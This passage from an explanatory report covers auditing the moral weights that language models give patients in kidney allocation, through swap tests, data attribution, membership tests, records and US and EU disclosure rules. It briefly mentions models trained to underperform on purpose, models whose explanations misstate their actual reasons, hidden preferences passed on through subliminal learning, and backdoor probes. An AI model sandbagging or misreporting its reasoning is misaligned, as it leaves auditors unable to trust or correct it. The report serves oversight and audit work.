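| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Asking the model directly was less accurate than picking one of the three answers at random, which would be right a third of the time. The team's own adapter, which processes the fine-tuning's contribution separately from the base model's, helped, but on new categories it beat always giving the most common answer by only about 8 points for Qwen and 1 for Gemma. These questions were only about the direction of a change, which is much easier to state than an exchange rate.

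A hospital with the model's files could try a narrower version. An engineer would train a few hundred kidney adapters on labels generated from known exchange rates, then train one more adapter to state each rate. The method has worked best so far on behaviours that resemble its training examples, so the narrower version has a reasonable chance of working, but nobody has tested it on moral weights.

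### From condos to kidneys

Plunkett and Atkinson studied attribute weights for condos, washing machines and hotels, not lives. A developer has little reason to train a model to give a particular answer about ceiling heights. But models do learn what they ought to say about age, disability or family, so their answers on those subjects may reflect that training more than how they actually choose.

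The closest evidence on moral choices is discouraging. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two models' stated rankings of values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but their choices implied that it came first. Using the same release of GPT-4o, Plunkett and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.46 for its ordinary preferences about consumer goods. The two questions differ, though, because ranking values in general is vaguer than stating weights for a described choice.

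Some evidence also supports asking. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations help predict their behaviour in related cases. When explanations were badly misleading, the features most involved were usually not protected characteristics such as race or sex. The paper attributes the errors mainly to the difficulty of putting the relevant reasoning into words, not to models hiding a bias.

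However, a model can give a correct recommendation and still explain it inaccurately. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which examines models for clinical decision support, reports that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful to the real causes than explanations of incorrect ones. A recommendation that looks sensible may therefore be a poor reason for a doctor to trust the model's explanation.

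### Using a self-report in an audit

A self-report can suggest an attribute to test, but it can't rule out a problem. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33% of the answers described something like this. On comparable models without that training, 15.8% did. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has this problem. One answer admitting it raises the chance to 47%, while one answer that doesn't mention it lowers the chance only to 25%. Asking again helps less than it seems, because the answers aren't independent.

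A vendor can also make the self-report match the record. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to report the assigned weights, and a vendor could similarly train a model to report a hospital's declared weights, regardless of how the model makes its choices. Even without training, a model can repeat the declared weights if they are in its system prompt.

The auditor should therefore ask early, while choosing what to test. Open questions such as "Which details in this file affected your recommendation?" are more useful than a list of attributes, since the answers may include something nobody thought to list. The auditor should put the same questions to the base model and the last approved version, with the same precautions as for the test pairs. A detail that only the new version mentions, such as regular visitors, is a better lead than one all three mention, which may just be common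 sense about patients.

Either way, the auditor needs to test the lead on paired files. If the hospital has barred the use of marital status and the model denies using it, the auditor still has to run the pairs for marital status.

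## Tracing a change to its cause and to the person responsible

Suppose the test pairs confirm that the hospital's model favours patients with dependents more than it did last year. The hospital will ask who did this, but four separate questions need answers:

- Which component changed the recommendation: the base model, the adapter, the system prompt or a setting?
- Which data produced that component?
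- Who made the change?
- Who had the authority to approve it, and did they?

Experiments on the model can identify the component that caused a change and narrow down the training data behind it, but only the organisation's records can identify the engineer or show whether a committee agreed. The component, the data and the approval may each involve different people. For example, an engineer could install an adapter that the ethics committee had approved, when neither knew that a contractor had mislabelled the training data.

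### Swapping components

Suppose the update changed both the adapter and the system prompt. The auditor runs all four combinations of old and new on the same pairs and records how often each favours the patient with dependents.

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old adapter | 45% | 47% |
| New adapter | 55% | 70% |

The new adapter alone adds 10 percentage points and the new prompt alone adds 2, but together they add 25. The remaining 13 points appear only when both are present. Perhaps the prompt includes an instruction to consider each patient's family situation, which has little effect unless the adapter has strengthened the model's response to family details.

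The engineer who wrote the prompt can truthfully say that it added only 2 points. The engineer who trained the adapter can just as truthfully say that the prompt added 15, because the share was 55% before the prompt changed and 70% afterwards. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to settle such disputes in 1953, which is to average what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join:

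adapter = ½[(55 − 45) + (70 − 47)] = ½(10 + 23) = 16.5

prompt = ½[(47 − 45) + (70 − 55)] = ½(2 + 15) = 8.5

The two figures add up to 25, and each component gets half of the joint 13 points. Halving the joint points is a reasonable convention, but other splits would fit the data equally well. The Shapley split also doesn't predict the effect of a repair. Restoring the old adapter would lower the share by 23 points, not 16.5, and restoring the old prompt would lower it by 15. An audit report should therefore give all four percentages, with the Shapley split as an optional summary.

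The joint effect is also harder to measure than the others. With 400 independent answers for each combination, its 95% margin of error is nearly 10 points either way. Part of an apparent joint effect can come from the logistic model's S-shaped curve, because the same change in the choice model's score u moves a percentage further near 50% than near 0% or 100%. The auditor can check this by converting the percentages to u. Here the adapter alone adds 0.40 to u, the prompt alone adds 0.08 and both together add 1.05, so most of the joint effect remains.

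Testing every combination of five components would take 32 runs. A smaller test adds each new component separately to the old version and removes each one separately from the new version, which takes 12 runs including the two complete versions.

Real interactions can be far larger than the invented one. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters under a system prompt that told a Qwen model it was ChatGPT. The adapters unintentionally gave the model a preference for wolves. When asked its favourite animal, it mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under the training prompt, 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Without any adapter, the figure was 8.9%. An auditor who tested these adapters under the default prompt would have cleared them. Auditors should restore the approved prompt instead of deleting the new one,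 because an empty prompt is a third condition with its own effects.

The same approach works on single lines of a prompt. In July 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, the company ran ablations, which are tests that remove or alter one part at a time. In its account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), xAI blamed three lines of instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI could run these tests because it had the full prompt and could rerun the model. A hospital that rents its model would have to ask the vendor to run them.

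### Retraining from the declared data

If the swap test points to the adapter, the auditor can check whether the declared data would have produced it. An engineer trains new adapters from the recorded data, base model and settings, and the auditor measures their exchange rates. Retraining the kidney adapter would take little compute, since Dickerson and colleagues trained it on 3,960 short examples in a single pass.

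One retrained copy isn't enough for a comparison with the running adapter, because training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples. Suppose five copies trained with different random seeds give a dependent as much weight as 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 years of age. Another adapter made the same way should fall between about 9 and 16 years 95% of the time. If the running adapter's figure is 20 years, something outside the record probably affected it, such as extra data, altered labels or a different learning rate. If the figure is 13 years, the declared data could explain it, though other data might have produced the same result.

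The engineer must use the same base model, because the same human judgments had very different effects on the two models that Han and colleagues trained. A vendor who retrains on a newer base model and reports a different exchange rate therefore has not shown that the data caused the difference.

Retraining can also isolate the effect of part of the data. If the hospital mixed volunteers' answers with its transplant committee's past decisions, an engineer can replace the committee's decisions with the same number of additional volunteer answers and train again. If the exchange rate falls from 20 years to 12, the committee's decisions caused most of the shift.

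### Attributing the change to training examples

Retraining without each of 3,960 examples in turn would be slow, so researchers estimate the result instead. Training-data attribution gives every training example a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. Many methods are based on this formula:

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is a training example, q is the output to explain, and L is the loss, the model's error in predicting a text. The gradient ∇L gives how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. The Hessian, H, corrects for how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A high score means that training on d should have made q more likely.

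Data attribution methods have serious trouble with adapters. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. They measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. When each fact came from one document, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. When each fact came from 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. In another task, similar to triage, the model learned rules for sending items to a queue according to one deciding attribute. No gradient-based method found more than 32% of the documents behind those rules.

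Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the way these methods average over a whole document when only a few words matter. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When a model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the gradient of the token's log-probability is only 1% of the gradient of its log-odds, even if that token states the fact. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. The share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method, though the queue rules remained harder to trace.

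Moral weights are probably even harder to trace. Nearly all of the 3,960 kidney decisions carry some information about the exchange rate between age and dependents, so an auditor can't attribute it to a small set of examples. Simple keyword search did well in these tests because the invented names were distinctive, but every kidney case uses the same words. An auditor would do better to add up the scores by group, such as labeller or year, and then retrain without the highest-scoring group to see whether the exchange rate changes.

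The answer can also depend on the choice of method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 LoRA-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, or the similarity or shared words of the texts. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind, while guessing would be right half the time. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with those based on text similarity. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, so the parties to a dispute should agree on one before anyone sees the scores.

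### Testing whether the vendor used particular records

Sometimes the hospital has a narrower suspicion, for example that the vendor trained on the committee's past decisions without permission. A membership test estimates whether a given text was in the training data. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look at the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of the correct token even when the model still gives another token a higher probability. Their score compares the correct tokens' probabilities at these positions with those in the base model, and divides the total rise by the total fall.

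At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused texts, the test detected 99.0% of the training texts in one collection of news articles after full fine-tuning of Llama-2 7B, but only 17.6% after training a LoRA. For the much smaller GPT-2, detection fell from 82.6% to 1.5%.

Even a 17.6% detection rate is useful if the hospital has many records. If the vendor had trained on 1,000 committee decisions, the test should flag about 176 of them, compared with about 10 if it hadn't. The auditor needs a control group of similar decisions, such as ones the same committee made in the same years but the vendor never received, because a difference in style between the two groups could produce the same gap.

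The kidney adapter would probably be harder to test. It was trained for one pass, while Ilić and colleagues trained for three. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) attributes the success of membership tests mainly to overfitting, and a single pass causes less of it. Most of Ilić and colleagues' false alarms were also short texts, and the kidney cases are short. If a test flags none of the records, that is therefore weak evidence that the vendor didn't use them.

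Arazzi and Nocera (2026) propose a probe in *LoRA as Oracle* that examines labels as well as texts. They train a small new adapter on the suspected data, train another on the same data with the labels shuffled, and compare the sizes of the two updates. A model that has already learned the real labels needs a smaller update to fit them. They use the probe mainly to find backdoors in classifiers. On kidney decisions, the probe might not distinguish a model trained on the committee's choices from one that happens to agree with them.

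### When harmless-looking data carries a preference

All this assumes that someone who found the right examples would recognise them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that they might not, because of an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. In their experiment, a teacher model whose system prompt tells it to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then often names cats when asked for its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

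Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the adapter. For Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Their evidence supports this well for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses. A hospital would probably use a LoRA anyway, so the conclusion offers it little reassurance.

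Nobody in these experiments transmitted a moral weight, and the effect is fragile. Still, a hospital whose vendor generated practice cases with another model can't confirm that the cases are free of unwanted preferences just by reading them. It should record which model wrote the cases and under which system prompt. If a retrained adapter shows the unwanted preference, an engineer can train another on cases written by the same model under a neutral prompt. If the preference disappears, it probably came from the original prompt. Both runs must keep the original base model, adapter rank and training prompt, since changing any of these could remove the effect.

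### Records that identify a person

An adapter file doesn't reliably identify its author, and a careless engineer and a dishonest one could produce identical files. To find the person responsible, an auditor has to combine several kinds of records.

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Which account changed which line of a prompt or script, and when | People share accounts, and some systems let users type any author name |
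| Training log | The base model, data and settings, and the account that started the run | Someone may have replaced the data file without renaming it |
| Access record | Which accounts opened or copied the files | A stolen password makes an outsider look like an employee |
| Deployment log | Which version went live, and when | A change made by hand on the server may leave no entry |
| Sign-off | Who approved the change | The approval may cover a different version |

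If the training log, the sign-off and the signed manifest all contain the hash of the running adapter, they refer to the same file.

xAI's troubles in May 2025 show how much depends on such records. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including business software. Users could see the behaviour but not its cause. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it circumvented the company's review process for prompts.

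A swap test inside xAI could have identified the prompt as the cause. But no experiment on the model could have shown when the prompt was changed or that the change had skipped review, so those facts must have come from internal records. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI then restored the previous prompt.

Much less is public about who made the change. CNN reported that xAI blamed a "rogue employee" without identifying the person. That phrase isn't in xAI's statement as VentureBeat reproduced it. It does appear in the VentureBeat article in a reply that Grok generated for a user, but that reply isn't evidence about xAI's staff. xAI also didn't publish the altered text or explain how the change got past review, and Newsday noted that its explanation came nearly two days after the change. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word for which component was changed, when it was changed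 and that the change was unauthorised, and they don't know who made it.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up round-the-clock monitoring. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits the company with regularly releasing the full prompts, and reports no such transparency for the main systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But a published prompt isn't a deployment log. When xAI blamed the line about political correctness for the July incident, Willison found that it was missing from the published history. Willison recommended replacing xAI's manual process with one that publishes each prompt automatically when it goes live.

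### Deliberate, accidental and inherited moral weights

A moral weight is deliberate if somebody chose it, or chose data in order to produce it. It is accidental if it arose as a side effect of a change made for another reason, and inherited if it was already in the base model.

Inherited moral weights are the easiest to identify, because the auditor can measure the base model. In the kidney study, fine-tuning changed the weight that the open models gave to dependents. A hospital that used one of those models without an adapter would have adopted the original weight without anyone at the hospital choosing it.

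Deliberate and accidental weights can look identical in the model, so the auditor has to look for evidence of intent, such as instructions to labellers, messages about the change or earlier test results that somebody saw and ignored. Both Grok incidents involved a changed prompt, but xAI described the May change as directing Grok to give a particular answer. In July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update had unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Somebody had originally written those instructions on purpose, but their return was accidental.

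### Who is responsible when nobody chose the weight

Suppose the hospital's model inherited a preference for patients with fewer dependents, and nobody at the developer, vendor or hospital knew. Their ignorance would be closer to negligence than to bad luck, because a few thousand test questions would have revealed the preference before the model affected any patient. Another view is that nobody is to blame, because people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control, and nobody can foresee everything a trained model will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The argument is weaker for moral weights, which an auditor can measure in advance, than for a freak error.

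Others would hold the hospital responsible, since it has authority over its recommendations and could have refused to use the model. But a hospital that rents a model can't inspect its training and may not hear about updates. That is a reason to hold the developer or vendor responsible, since they can see more and profit from the sale. A developer, though, can't test a general model for every use, and a slight preference about dependents may do no harm until someone asks the model to allocate kidneys.

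The doctor who signs the form is the most visible candidate for responsibility but probably the worst one, because doctors see one pair of patients at a time and either recommendation may look reasonable. A shift from 45% to 70% shows up only across many cases.

If each party did something small and defensible, they may share the responsibility, but saying so gives a patient nobody to ask for an explanation. Dickerson and colleagues warn that even when a human makes the final decision, a model's behaviour may reflect training artefacts or developers' assumptions instead of the values of the people it affects.

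Much of the disagreement comes from treating blame and answerability as the same thing. Blame depends on what someone knew or should have found out, so there may be nobody to blame for a weight that no one could have foreseen. Answerability is the duty to explain the weight and correct it, and it can come with a role, whoever caused the problem. The hospital naturally owes this duty to its patients because it decides whether to use the model, and the vendor owes the hospital the records and test access needed to fulfil it. This is one reason the approval field in the moral-weight record should name a body before anything goes wrong.

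Once someone has measured a weight that nobody chose, leaving it in place soon becomes a choice too. If the hospital discovers in March that its model favours patients with fewer dependents and is still using the model unchanged in June, the hospital has decided to keep that preference, even if the developer caused it.

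## What current rules require vendors to disclose

A hospital that must explain its recommendations to patients needs records from its vendor, but the main laws on AI disclosure entitle it to only some of them. Suppose an integrator's new adapter cuts the moral weight of a dependent from the equivalent of 20 years of age to 5. Several rules in the United States and the European Union could require some disclosure about that update, such as a training summary, a bias test or a notice of a harmful change, though none requires disclosure of the exchange rate between dependents and years of age.

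### What US federal agencies must request

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-26-04, is a memo telling US federal agencies what to request when they buy a language model. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal purchasing. Outside national security, it covers every language model an agency buys, however the agency uses or modifies it. Veterans Affairs hospitals must follow the memo, but private hospitals need not, and it applies to vendors only through their contracts with agencies.

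The memo sets a minimum that agencies must always request, plus further items for agencies that decide they need more.

| Item | Must the agency request it? | What it could reveal about the new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Whether the developer allows the model to be used for allocating care |
| Model, system or data cards | Yes | Training summary, known risks and test scores, often for the developer's original model only |
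| User guides and a way to report bad outputs | Yes | Very little |
| System prompts and training steps that affect factual accuracy | No | Whether a prompt mentions patients' families |
| Results and methods of bias tests | No | A shift, but only if the tests varied the number of dependents |
| Controls added by a vendor that did not develop the model | No | That somebody fine-tuned it |

The item on added controls lists fine-tuning, system prompts, classifiers and filters. If the agency asks, the integrator has to disclose that it added an adapter, but not how the adapter affected any moral weight. The item applies only when the vendor isn't the model's developer. If the developer had trained the same adapter, the closest item would be the one on training that affects the factuality of outputs. The developer could reasonably reply that this item doesn't apply either, because who should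 get a kidney is not a question of fact.

The rules are also weak on updates. In a footnote, Vought advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. If an agency doesn't write this into its contract, a vendor could accurately describe an adapter and later replace it without disclosing anything about the new one.

Under the memo, agencies should also avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as "specific model weights", which here means parameters. Most agencies will therefore be unable to do weight diffing. They can still ask for hashes, which reveal no parameters, and for tools that compare outputs across models. These tools are among the memo's optional items, and an auditor could use them for behavioural diffing.

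Vought gives the disclosures some force by telling agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. This supports ending the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. But the problem must breach one of the memo's two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and a changed exchange rate may breach neither.

The memo exempts models that an agency uses under a free open-source licence, but advises agencies to check them before use. Under the memo, an agency that develops its own language model should document how it trained and evaluated the model. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. An agency that wants disclosures after that date should write the requirements into the contract rather than only refer to the memo.

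### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has its own contract clause for language models, numbered 552.239-7001. GSA's draft of 6 March 2026 covered AI systems in general, but on 17 June GSA replaced it with a draft about language models that process government data (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

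GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that applies to a whole category of contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

The clause applies to contractors that sell the government a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. Contractors must also pass it on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or monitor the model, if the model processes government data. A company the integrator hires to train its adapter would probably be bound too.

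**Notice of changes.** The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes it less truthful or less capable. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice can arrive after the change has already affected patients. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

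That is close to what an auditor would want to read, but the integrator may never have to send it. For example, it might train the adapter to read scanned notes better and accidentally change how much weight the model gives to dependents. If it then tests the new version only on scanned notes and finds an improvement, it has nothing to report. Even if it noticed the change, it could argue that counting a dependent as 5 years of age is no more biased than counting one as 20. That argument would be much weaker if the change affected the weight given to disability or race.

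Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. An agency that already has its test pairs could easily put 2,400 questions to both versions in 15 days. But a new adapter on the same base model may not count as a replacement, and then the agency would get no overlap period.

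The right also weakens when another company controls the underlying model. The contractor then has five business days to pass on that company's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Zava cites Anthropic's announcement on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An integrator whose triage tool ran on that version would have had 61 days to move the tool to another model, repeat any fine-tuning and give its customers time to test the result.

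**Government tests.** The clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, which would include the adapter, the system prompt and the settings. Contractors must make best efforts to provide the testing tools. Will quotes the list of test subjects, which includes bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could therefore test how much weight the model gives age relative to dependents. An agency can also suspend its use of the model at any time.

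This part of the clause is the most likely to reveal the shift, and it works even if the vendor has noticed nothing. But the agency needs test pairs, a saved baseline from the approved version and a reason to look.

For systems that act in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the actions the system records, including which model handled a request if that is recorded. The summary could help an auditor establish which model was running, but it is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

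When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned parameters, backups and derivatives, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion helps protect privacy, since an adapter can retain traces of its training files, but it also destroys the best evidence of what the model favoured. Before the contract ends, a hospital that expects a dispute over past allocations should give a written direction to keep the adapter, or at least save its hash and its answers to the test pairs.

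### Can a neutrality rule cover a choice between patients?

M-26-04 carries out a July 2025 executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order's neutrality principle might be useful to an auditor. It forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model unless the user has asked for them or can easily see them.

Weighing one patient's children against another patient's youth is a value judgment, and a doctor who sees only the recommendation can't see that judgment. If "ideological" covers judgments of this kind, the principle would work as a duty to disclose, which a vendor could meet by showing users the declared weights. The memo already provides for bias tests, disclosure of fine-tuning and a way for staff to report outputs that breach the principles, so an agency wouldn't need a separate procedure.

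The wording makes that reading hard to defend. Few people would call a preference for patients with dependents partisan, or even ideological. The memo's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, and a model could treat every pair evenly even if the weight of a dependent fell from 20 years to 5. The principle also covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so it would not cover accidental or inherited moral weights, or many of those learned from a hospital's past decisions.

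Neutrality is also the wrong standard for allocation. Any rule that ranks patients by age and dependents implies an exchange rate between the two, and ignoring dependents sets their value at zero years. A lottery gives neither attribute any weight, which is also a moral position. A hospital needs to know whether the model's exchange rate is the one its committee approved, and a test for political balance can't show that.

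The history of the GSA clause supports the narrower reading. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the June draft's section on "Unbiased AI Principles" included criteria on where a model's operator is incorporated and whether a foreign government could compel it to disclose data. These criteria have little to do with how a model weighs values, though they may be reasonable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft. The final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

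GSA removed the language that came closest to covering a hidden value judgment but kept the government's right to test for whatever it chooses. This is probably a net gain for an audit of moral weights, because a right to run test pairs is more useful than an argument about what counts as ideology. The memo's neutrality principle still applies to agencies, and an agency that wants to use it for patients should define the moral weights it cares about in the contract.

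### US health software

A US rule known as HTI-1 comes closer to the hospital's situation. The federal health department's technology office adopted it to set conditions for certified health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals that don't use certified software can lose Medicare money, so the large vendors seek certification. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software has had to let users see 31 "source attributes", which are facts about the tool. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include a language model that recommends one patient over another.

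| Group | Number | What the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | Developer, funding, what the tool produces and in what form |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | How the training data were selected, whom they represent, whether they suit the setting, and which listed patient variables the tool uses |
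| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer sought fair outputs and reduced bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, on what data and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data, and studies of outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness, and results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

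The listed patient variables include race, sex, date of birth and social circumstances. A hospital could therefore learn that its tool uses age, but not whether the tool gives ten years of age the same weight as half a dependent or as two dependents. The adapter would not change the entry for age, because the model used the same inputs before and after the update.

The fairness entries are more promising. If the developer measured fairness between patients with and without dependents, a fall from 20 years to 5 would probably change the result. But the developer chooses the measure, and most fairness measures compare groups such as men and women. Developers must keep the source attributes up to date, so the hospital should save a copy at each update and compare the copies. If the fairness score is unchanged after the model gets a new adapter, the hospital would have good reason to ask whether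 anyone repeated the test.

HTI-1 also has a large gap, because it makes the developer of the record software responsible only for tools it supplies as part of that software. If the hospital rents its triage model from someone else, or trains its own adapter, no vendor has to fill in the 31 entries. The software must still give the hospital somewhere to record them, and the hospital could conveniently link to the moral-weight record there.

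In December 2025 the same office proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes from certification. The proposal itself doesn't end vendors' obligation to supply them, but a final rule adopting it would. Before relying on HTI-1, an auditor should check which certification rules were in force on the date of the update. Entries that a vendor supplied while the duty applied remain useful as evidence of what it knew at the time. Removing the attributes would have relatively little effect on an audit of moral weights, since they never included an exchange rate, but the hospital would lose a standard list of who built the tool, on what data and for which patients.

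### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most promising wording of these laws. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, must write technical documentation that includes what the system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". For a triage tool, an honest entry could be: "The tool imitates the choices of 132 volunteers and gives having a dependent the same weight as an age difference of about 12 years."

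The Act doesn't define "parameters", which could mean either the factors a system considers or the numbers inside a neural network. A provider that chose the second meaning could give a much less useful description, saying that training minimised prediction error and that all 14 billion parameters contribute to the output. The documentation must also explain trade-offs, but only those between technical ways of meeting the Act's requirements, such as accuracy against robustness, not those between patients.

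The provider must also describe where its training data came from, how people labelled it, and what relevant changes it has made over the system's lifetime. A complete file should therefore mention the new adapter and the cases used to train it, which would help an auditor trace the change even if the file gives no exchange rate.

The hospital normally won't see this file. The provider keeps it for ten years after putting the system on the market and gives it to the authorities on request. The hospital gets instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A regulator that asked for the file and recognised what the entry meant could therefore find an undisclosed moral weight that the hospital could not.

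The list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. It doesn't name organ allocation, but a kidney allocation tool could still be high-risk, either because it falls under public healthcare services or because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs outside approval.

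None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so a hospital that suspects a change today can't rely on them. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The duties for general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document what the model is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its parameters, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter description of its capabilities and limits. A general-purpose model's developer doesn't know who will use it to allocate kidneys, so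 the documentation is unlikely to mention patients' dependents.

### When training an adapter makes someone a provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider itself and have to document its modification. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning, such as the training of the kidney adapter, uses far less.

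A common estimate of the computing power for training is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The adapter and its base model involve nearly the same number of parameters, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the number of tokens. If each of the 3,960 kidney decisions is 200 tokens long, one pass uses 792,000 tokens. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is about 12 trillion. Reaching it would take at least 60 billion kidney decisions, about 15 million times as many as the adapter used. The gap is wider still because training an adapter takes somewhat less computing power per token than this formula assumes.

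A modifier that can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took may instead use a fixed figure, a third of 10²³ operations. The kidney adapter, with about 14.8 billion parameters, takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ operations and still falls short of that figure by a factor of more than 400,000.

The threshold is reasonable in that it identifies companies that have in effect made a new general-purpose model and spares everyone else from documenting small changes. But the adapter that raised Qwen-3-14B's agreement with the volunteers from 58% to 77% would fall below it.

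The rules for high-risk systems don't use a computing threshold. Once they apply, a hospital or reseller becomes the provider of an existing high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Whether cutting the weight of a dependent from 20 years to 5 would qualify is uncertain, because the Act's requirements don't specify an exchange rate. A vendor could also avoid the question by including customers' fine-tuning in its original assessment.

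The rules are clearer when someone changes a model's purpose. A hospital that fine-tunes a general chatbot to triage emergency patients will become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the adapter is small. The chatbot's developer will have to cooperate and supply the information the hospital needs, unless the developer has clearly ruled out such uses. From December 2027, the hospital will have to write the technical documentation itself, including the entry on what its model is designed to optimise for.

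## Writing the requirement into a contract

None of these rules entitles the hospital to know how many years of age its model counts a dependent for, but a contract can. The hospital and its vendor are free to agree on a range for the exchange rate, a test that measures it and a remedy if the model falls outside the range. The terms should come in this order, because most of them depend on earlier ones:

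1. The hospital's ethics committee approves declared weights and attaches them to the contract.
2. The vendor supplies a signed manifest with the hash of every base model, adapter, system prompt and settings file in the product.
3. The hospital runs an acceptance test on exactly those files, and starts paying when they pass.
4. The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing anything in the manifest, and the hospital repeats the test before using the new version on patients.
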